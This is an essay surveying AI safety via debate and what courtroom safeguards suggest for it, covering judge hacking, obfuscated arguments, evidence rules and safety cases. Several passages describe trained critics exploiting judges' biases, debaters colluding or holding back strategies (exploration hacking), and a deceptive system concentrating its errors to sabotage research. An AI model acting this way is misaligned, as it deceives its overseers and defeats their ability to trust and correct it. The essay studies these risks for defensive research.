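The Philadelphia murder cases suggest that a trial lawyer's skill can change the verdict on the same facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested a narrower version of this claim. In its experiment, 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with a known culprit, without having seen the stories themselves. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias in human judgement, without changing the facts of the story.

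The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2 points), whether or not that side was right. Only 30 per cent of readers could identify the manipulated side afterwards. Of those who could, 48 per cent had voted for it, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation can work when nobody objects, much as invalid forensic testimony did in the trials Garrett and Neufeld studied. It doesn't test whether an alert opponent could have stopped the manipulation.

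Readers were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. If order did cause it, an effect of that size would be alarming in a criminal trial, where the prosecution presents its case first.

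### What training on verdicts produces

A judge's accuracy in one debate doesn't tell developers how a system will behave after thousands of verdicts have shaped it. Suppose a system answers questions, a critic attacks the answers, and the system earns a reward whenever the judge accepts an answer. If the judge accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, then answering correctly raises the chance of a reward by

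*a* − *b*.

Suppose 90 per cent of the system's answers are right.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*a*) | 95% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | 60% | 5% |
| Incentive to be right (*a* − *b*) | 35 points | 35 points |
| Correct verdicts | 89.5% | 45.5% |

The suspicious judge is wrong more than half the time, yet gives the system just as much reason to answer correctly. Training fails when the system finds a way to get wrong answers accepted as often as right ones, because *a* − *b* then falls to zero. Winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors is called judge hacking.

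*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win could make judges more accurate. A 2023 attempt had produced no significant improvement. In these experiments, the systems had to defend assigned answers to questions about a text.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, let an AI system choose its own answers to competition maths problems. A critic trained alongside it, and a much weaker model judged the answers. The system's answers became more accurate during training, more so than when it trained without a critic. But the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every answer harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

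The suspicious judge in the table would produce roughly this result. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. A prosecutor who cared only about convictions would have similar incentives. The published results come from one training run per set of rules, so they show that accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, but not how often this happens.

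### A critic that keeps the judge reliable

The best evidence on training so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is training in which an AI model's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve hard maths problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. For comparison, they trained one version without a critic and another directly on the known answers.

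| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Training on a judge's verdicts gave a score of 72.6, and training on the truth gave 77.3. Adding a critic to the judge's verdicts raised the score to 74.7, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

The change in accuracy after the peak matters more than these two points. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. One way of exploiting the judge appeared in about 90 per cent of the system's solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers don't know the right answers to most questions on which they would want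 to use debate, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

This supports the argument for adversarial trials that an opponent can restrain a party who would otherwise mislead the judge. In Albertazzi's experiment with two senders, competition had almost no such benefit. Those senders could only report numbers, whereas DeepMind's critic could point to a specific step in a solution.

The benefit also depended on controlling the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also point out that a short limit may prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

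Telling the critic to be honest had little effect. One set of instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, while another asked for the strongest case against every solution. Under both, the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so later, and by the end it behaved the same way under either set of instructions. This resembles the adversarial allegiance that Murrie found among forensic experts.

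Training on verdicts also overrode an instruction in the other direction. When the solver was told to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to a similar peak. But instructed dishonesty is a mild form, and a system that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. This training worked slowly, although a separate version of the critic easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Similarly, the defence pathologist at Sally Clark's trial was right about the cot-death figure but did not persuade the jury.

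### More rounds and unequal debaters

In Fluet and Lanzi's model of a trial, re-examination undid most of the damage from cross-examination. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

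Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that longer debates made judge hacking less severe. They imitated some effects of training with less compute by generating several responses and keeping whichever did best with the judge. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Extra rounds may therefore help mainly when the judge is weak or the debaters have learned to exploit it.

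The evidence conflicts on whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Gould and colleagues gained almost nothing by optimising both sides instead of using a fixed critic. In the DeepMind experiment, a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. The method may explain the difference, since picking the best of several responses can't produce behaviour that the original model almost never shows.

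Few of these experiments pitted a strong debater against a weak one. A small project, *When the smarter AI lies better*, did so with a dishonest model about 50 times the size of its opponent, and debate failed to protect the judge. The debaters could not run code to test each other's claims, so the weaker one could not settle the dispute with evidence. The result fits Galanter's account of unequal parties, but one small project can't show how unequal debaters can be before debate fails.

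### When nobody can find the flaw

Obfuscated arguments remain a problem even when the debaters have equal skill and full access to the evidence. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a bridge is safe and supports this with a 100-step calculation that contains one mistake. The honest debater has good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because a similar bridge collapsed, but neither debater knows which step is wrong.

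If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the step is sound and the judge sees the challenge fail. If it only says there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge learns little, because anyone could say the same about a correct calculation of that length. McLachlan was in much the same position at Seema Misra's trial, but access to the error records would have helped him. Disclosure can't help the honest debater, which already has the whole calculation.

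Barnes and colleagues set out to find either rules that make debate work or a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. Obfuscated arguments may be such a dishonest strategy. They also limit the practical value of the PSPACE theorem, which assumes that the honest debater can always find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't need to find it. A simplified version goes like this:

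1. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, such as "step 1 is correct".
2. The other system, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two systems debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can check.

In the bridge example, the estimator could give each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole calculation is correct is

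0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent,

so the judge should not accept the conclusion. To rescue it, the dishonest prover has to pick an estimate that is too low. It doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it has no better estimate to offer for any step. The estimator has expressed justified doubt about the whole argument without identifying the flaw.

But a correct calculation of 100 steps would get the same 37 per cent if each step were equally uncertain. The proof therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds despite small doubts about its parts. Several independent load tests, for example, would support the bridge's safety even if one of them might be faulty. Likewise, a prosecution can lose a weak witness and still succeed if other evidence supports the same conclusion, but not if every step in its case depends on the one before. An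 AI system may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims.

The protocol also assumes that the honest side has about as much computing power as its opponent, and that systems trained under these rules learn to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version with trained language models and tested it on questions about long texts. They designed the rewards to follow the theory but found that the incentives did not work as intended.

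### Errors that every judge makes

Breaking an argument into small claims also assumes that people can check each one correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what happens when they sometimes make mistakes. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person does each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the claim, a true claim survives 20 checks only about 67 per cent of the time.

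Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones, because developers can put the same question to several people. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic errors as a separate problem, because asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. McAuliff, Kovera and Núñez found systematic errors in people eligible for jury service, who overlooked an obvious rival explanation for a study's results.

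A lawyer can exploit such a blind spot when a case happens to involve it, but a trained debater may be able to steer every argument towards it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of different kinds of people might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested some panels of this sort, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the judges. Their figures therefore measure a judge's accuracy in ordinary debates, which may be much higher than in debates where one side has learned what that judge tends to get wrong.

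## Which courtroom safeguards work, and would they carry over to AI debate?

Common-law courts supplement the contest between advocates with rules about what a jury may hear, which records each side must hand over, how sure the fact-finder has to be, and who can reopen a decision. Designers of AI debate could copy many of these safeguards, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few of them on accuracy, and some serve other purposes.

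### Keeping misleading evidence from the jury

American federal courts admit relevant evidence unless a rule excludes it. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. For example, gruesome photographs of a victim may add little to the pathologist's testimony but make jurors more eager to convict somebody.

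Rule 403 assumes that jurors sometimes do better with less information. Suppose a piece of evidence should double the odds that the defendant is guilty, but jurors treat it as multiplying them by 20. Hearing it makes their odds ten times too high, while not hearing it leaves them at half what they should be, so the judge should exclude it. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 10 and jurors multiply them by 20, the judge should admit it. In general, if the right multiplier is *L* (more than 1) and the jurors use *M*, exclusion brings their odds closer to the right ones when

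*M* > *L*².

A trial judge has to guess both numbers, and often guesses badly. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a similar test for defendants who testify. The prosecution may sometimes reveal a defendant's earlier conviction to suggest that he is untruthful. Many judges have wrongly let in convictions for crimes like the one charged, which jurors may take as a sign that he committed this one too. In May 2026 the committee voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test.

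A court has to exclude evidence before the fact-finder hears it. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined the results of 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence influenced mock jurors even after a judge had told them to ignore it. An AI debate would therefore need a separate screener to remove misleading arguments before the debate's judge reads them.

The debaters themselves could also object to arguments. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. An honest debater could then steer the debate away from a judge's known weaknesses. But a dishonest one could try to block the claim that would expose it, so somebody would have to rule on each objection, and that person might share the judge's biases.

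### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 sets a stricter test for experts. The side calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. Nobody knows how much this improves verdicts, and the surveys of American judges suggest that many can't assess scientific methods well.

Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover an AI system's output when no expert presents it. For example, a police officer might testify that a facial recognition program identified the defendant, without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the committee published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the Rule 702 tests to such "machine-generated evidence", except for the output of basic scientific instruments (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*).

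Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman's report. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only artificial intelligence, require notice to the other side, and normally require an expert to explain the system. It decided to consult technology specialists before publishing the new version. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to consider whether courts need the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

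The law professor Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes using the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. He would extend it to what an AI system told them, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) explains. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI process.

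An AI debater can at least answer questions, but its explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer. The committee's draft notes also suggest testing a system that nobody can explain by measuring its error rate in circumstances similar to those of the case. A developer could likewise test a debate method on questions with known answers before using it on similar questions whose answers are unknown.

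### Experts who work for the court

In the 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, saying the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges each appointed their own panel of scientists to examine the evidence. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) evaluated both panels for the federal courts' research agency.

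| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Scientists | 4 | 4 |
| Task | Advise the judge on whether to admit the plaintiffs' experts | Report on the science and record testimony for later trials |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $2 million, more than half of it for lawyers to represent the scientists |

Three of the four Oregon advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. In 1998 the national panel found no link between implants and connective tissue disease. Later independent scientific reviews reached the same conclusions as both panels, which is unusually good evidence that a safeguard produced accurate findings. But those reviews drew on much of the same research, so the agreement shows that the panels reported the science faithfully but doesn't show that the science was right.

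In one later case, a federal judge didn't let the jury hear the national panel's findings. The jury reached the opposite conclusion and awarded $10 million, and the judge then overturned the award for lack of scientific evidence.

Finding neutral scientists was difficult. The Oregon judge asked his first cousin, a medical school professor, to search for candidates, and most of those approached were too busy. Many toxicologists and immunologists had worked for the manufacturers. A member of the national panel turned out to have asked one manufacturer to help fund an unrelated conference. The judge kept this scientist on the panel but let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask about it at length.

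The advocates remained important. They gave the national panel more than 35 feet of documents and questioned its members over eight days. A defence lawyer told Hooper and colleagues that the parties' own experts were more candid in front of fellow scientists. The panels were therefore more like a neutral expert added to the contest than a replacement for it.

Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, attributes judges' past reluctance to use them to respect for the adversarial system. However, the national panel cost only about $74 per case, compared with about $1,100 for the Oregon panel, because all 27,000 of its cases depended on the same scientific question.

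Developers of AI debate could use human specialists in a similar way. If thousands of debates depended on whether a certain chemical reaction is possible, specialists could settle that point once and every judge could rely on it. But for questions that no human specialist can answer, the neutral expert would have to be another AI system.

### Experts questioned together

Australian courts often hear opposing experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The judge leads a discussion of one issue at a time, and the experts can answer each other directly. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) quotes an English judge who questioned three experts this way in 2011, in a dispute about the care of a disabled child. He asked each expert the same questions, then let the lawyers ask theirs. The evidence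 took four hours, when it might have taken two days. English courts tested the method in Manchester from 2010 and wrote it into their rules in 2013.

Supporters hope that having opposing experts give evidence together, in a "hot tub", will make them less partisan. In a 1999 survey described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Using the “Hot Tub”*, 35 per cent of judges named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35 per cent named the way lawyers present or test it. Edmond's *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) cites published criticism of that survey.

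The evidence that hot-tubbing works comes mostly from people who have used it. Lord Justice Jackson reported in a 2016 speech, *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, that it stopped experts from "getting away with" flawed evidence. The Civil Justice Council asked judges, lawyers and experts whether they thought it was achieving its aims. Neither source shows whether hot-tubbing led judges to more correct decisions. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward add in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* that the practice takes several forms, which makes it harder to evaluate as a single method.

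An AI debate could easily copy the format. The judge would put the same question to both debaters, who would each answer without seeing the other's reply, then respond to it. It would be harder to copy what makes human experts concede points, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues they will meet again. A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to concede, and the critic in Google DeepMind's experiment mostly stopped conceding as training went on.

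### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a court for scientific disputes in the journal *Science* in 1967. He wanted it to settle factual questions that affect public policy, such as whether a food additive causes cancer. In 1976 a presidential task force that he chaired described how it would work:

1. An advocate for each side lists the factual claims on which its case depends.
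2. Each side accepts or challenges the other's claims. Claims that nobody challenges become findings.
3. The advocates argue about the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges.
4. The judges publish their conclusions about the facts, without recommending a policy.

The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They could follow most of the arguments, unlike the lay judges in AI debate, and might find it easier to keep an open mind than specialists who had already taken sides.

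Some American officials supported trying the court as an experiment, but no government ever set it up. Critics thought it could not separate facts from values. For example, how many tumours in laboratory rats should count as proof that an additive is dangerous depends partly on whether one is more afraid of banning a safe additive or allowing a harmful one. Others worried that an official verdict would carry too much authority while the science was still changing, or that advocates would bring courtroom tactics into science.

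A dispute in Minnesota showed how hard it was to limit the argument to facts. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were trying to stop. The farmers also objected to how the utilities had chosen the route across their land, and the two sides never agreed on terms for a hearing.

UK AISI similarly limits its proposed use of AI debate to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding value judgements. A developer can choose questions more freely than a public court can, but the line between these questions and value judgements is still unclear. For example, UK AISI would use debate to assess whether an action is the right next step in a research project, and the answer may depend on how much risk or delay the researchers will accept.

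### Penalties for false statements

Even a small fine for lying worked well in the experiment with maths problems, but the experimenters never had to guess who was lying.

Suppose an AI judge penalises a debater for any statement that it decides is a lie. It catches real lies with probability *d* and wrongly condemns honest statements with probability *f*. If telling a lie raises the chance of winning by *g*, and a win is worth 1, a penalty of *F* makes honesty pay when

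(*d* − *f*)*F* > *g*.

Suppose a judge catches 30 per cent of lies and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of honest statements, and a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. To deter lying, the penalty must then be worth more than half a win. If the judge catches only 12 per cent of lies, it must be worth more than five wins. An honest debater would then lose more than half a win, on average, for each statement, and would do better to say as little as possible. Penalties therefore can't make up for a judge who can hardly tell lies from honest statements.

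Honest debaters also make mistakes. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater was caught saying something false in 8 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong. At least one honest debater lied, thinking it would help. Under a rule that anyone caught in a falsehood loses, the honest side would have lost these debates automatically.

### Compulsory disclosure

The evidence for disclosure is stronger than for most safeguards. In the experiment by Block and colleagues, adversarial procedure did better when the honest side had a clue to the hidden fact. The sub-postmasters won once their experts could search the error records.

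Advocates often need more than a summary of the evidence to challenge it. Schachtman Law's *Access to a Study Protocol & Underlying Data Reveals a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Test* (2024) argues that after the *Daubert* decision, experts learned to avoid scrutiny by relying on published studies. The opposing side then has to find the flaws in those studies, which may require their original plans and raw data. Similarly, an AI debater that cites a calculation should have to share the calculation and any failed attempts.

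Software could copy these records to the opponent automatically, but only if the debater has written them down. In the breast-implant litigation, the judge made the national panel disclose even its members' notes in the margins of articles. Scientists who expect to disclose their notes may write fewer of them, and a debater might learn to leave damaging reasoning out of any record its opponent can read.

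### How sure the judge has to be

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the fact-finder remains unsure, and the standard of proof determines how sure the fact-finder must be. If accepting a false claim costs *A* and rejecting a true one costs *R*, a judge who wants to keep the expected cost low should accept the claim only when its probability is above

*A* / (*A* + *R*).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly the standard in civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. A high standard reduces the more harmful kind of mistake, though it doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. Developers could require 50 per cent confidence to accept an answer to a trivia question and 99 per cent to approve a program that might delete a hospital's records.

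Stating the standard of proof as a number may help jurors apply it. In a 1985 experiment by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, mock jurors responded to different standards as intended when they saw percentages, but not when they read the usual legal definitions.

A judge's stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right 88 per cent of the time. A developer who accepted only those verdicts would have expected at most 5 per cent to be wrong, but 12 per cent were. Flawed questions explain part of the gap, since Michael and colleagues estimated that such questions limited overall accuracy to about 92.5 per cent.

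Michael and colleagues also suggest that when a debate becomes too complicated, the judge could accept an answer only if a debater has proved it, and otherwise leave the question undecided. This would stop judges from accepting claims just because the opponent failed to refute them, but much of debate's power comes from letting judges accept such claims. A dishonest debater could also prevent a correct decision by confusing the judge.

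The American evidence committee has drafted a procedure that would shift the burden of proof in disputes over deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images made by AI. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to present some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was probably genuine. AI debate could treat obfuscated arguments the same way. A debater who suspected a hidden mistake in a 100-step calculation for a bridge would need a specific reason for doubt, such as the collapse of a similar bridge. The opponent would then have to support the conclusion by another route. Without the requirement for a specific reason, a debater could block any long but correct argument just by calling it suspicious.

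### Panels and appeals

Panels of judges produced only modest gains in the debate experiments, but requiring unanimity would make a panel stricter. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and 80 per cent of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous panel will accept just 0.8 per cent of wrong answers, but it will also accept fewer right ones, about 51 per cent. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

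An appeal lets a new judge correct a decision. The American appeals that Garrett studied mostly reviewed procedure, but UK AISI proposes something closer to a full rehearing. Several debates would test whether an AI system's research paper was sound, and people would use the paper only if it passed all of them. As with a panel, this helps only if the debates don't all go wrong in the same way.

Sally Clark and many sub-postmasters eventually had their convictions quashed because of new evidence. Developers could keep a complete record of each AI debate so that outside specialists could reopen it later. Correcting a wrong verdict would be more complicated than quashing a conviction, because the verdict would already have influenced the system's training. The developer might have to train the system further or go back to an earlier version.

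### Could a neutral AI investigate instead?

Michael and colleagues point out that developers would already have to know how to train a neutral AI investigator to seek the truth, which is a reasonable objection to simply copying the role of a French or German judge.

But AI debate also needs a judge, and in large-scale training the judge would usually be another AI system. Developers who can't trust an AI system to investigate need some reason to trust one to judge. UK AISI's proposal suggests that the judge doesn't need superhuman ability, so developers could choose a model that tests show is too weak to plan a deception. An investigator may have to be almost as capable as the systems it questions, because it needs to know what to ask. The advantage of debate is therefore that it lets developers place their trust in a weaker system.

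The objection is less convincing for questions with known answers, because developers can train an investigator directly on those. In the DeepMind experiment, training on known maths answers produced a more accurate system than training with a judge and critic. But an investigator trained this way might not stay honest on questions nobody can check. Michael and colleagues raise a similar doubt about AI judges, which might become less reliable on subjects outside their training.

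Developers could also have a person question two AI systems, as the inquisitorial referees questioned the parties in the laboratory, or have human specialists investigate while AI advocates challenge their findings. Even if no one could build a neutral AI investigator, that would not show that AI debate works, because both methods might fail.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Opposing lawyers have different training and experience, so one may notice what the other missed. Two copies of an AI model have equal skill but also the same gaps in their knowledge. Using two different models might fill some of those gaps, but one would probably be the better debater.

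An AI debater can argue before the same judge thousands of times, compared with perhaps dozens for a lawyer, and learn which mistakes that judge makes. But repetition also lets developers change one rule, rerun the debates and measure the difference, which courts can't do with real trials. Training can also tolerate occasional random mistakes because their effects tend to cancel out over many debates, whereas a wrongful conviction harms the defendant however accurate the court is on average.

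The debaters might also collude. Because the game is zero-sum, a debater that cares only about its own reward in that debate can't gain by helping the other. But if both copies wanted to keep people from noticing a certain kind of flaw, each could stay silent about it, expecting the other to do the same, and their combined reward would be unchanged. UK AISI calls one version of this problem exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

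Human lawyers sometimes hold back too, perhaps to stay on good terms with a judge who gives them work. Their clients can complain or hire someone else. To check whether AI debaters are holding back, UK AISI suggests freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't leaving strong strategies unused.

Courts also follow rules that make it harder to find the truth but protect people's rights and relationships, or let them move on from a dispute. They may exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, they let lawyers keep their clients' admissions secret, and they treat most verdicts as final. An AI debater needs no right to silence, and giving it one would let it withhold information that the judge could use.

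### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system trained through debate. The system would do AI research in a sealed data centre, perhaps completing one or two weeks of human work in 12 hours. It would then return a paper, and the developers would reset the data centre.

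The developer would have to defend four claims. In the table, *ε* is the highest error rate the developer will accept.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | Further training brings little improvement, and the debaters aren't avoiding strong strategies | No reliable test for avoided strategies |
| Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a share *ε* of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of the judges | Human judges may make systematic mistakes |
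| The error rate stays below *ε* in use | Debates and training continue while people use the system | Updates must come fast enough to correct new behaviour |
| A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many wrong actions a disaster would require | The system might coordinate its mistakes |

For the first claim, the developer would need to train the debaters against strong deception as well as ordinary mistakes. Michael and colleagues warn against using only models already trained to be honest, because they may argue the dishonest side poorly. An honest debater trained against such weak opponents would never learn to answer more skilled deception.

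The fourth claim depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per session before it is reset, and sabotaging a research project would require ten wrong ones. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would take one wrong action per session on average. If mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 9 million, rising to about 54 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent.

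A deceptive system might not spread its mistakes evenly. Over 1,000 sessions, an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 1,000 wrong actions, and the system could make ten of them in one session. UK AISI would reset the data centre to prevent coordination between sessions, but acknowledges that copies of one system might still coordinate because they reason alike. The argument also applies only where a few mistakes can do little damage. It would not cover a criminal court, where a single wrong verdict can put an innocent person in prison for life.

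To support the second claim, specialists could check a random sample of answers. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks without a mistake. But specialists can check only questions within their own ability, and the error rate might be higher on harder ones.

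The debate rules also need more work. UK AISI based its sketch on prover-estimator debate, which does not catch a debater who shifts the meaning of a word, as in the dispute over the iceberg. UK AISI hopes later rules will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

UK AISI concluded in 2025 that existing techniques could not support a strong safety argument of this kind. It expected reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure.
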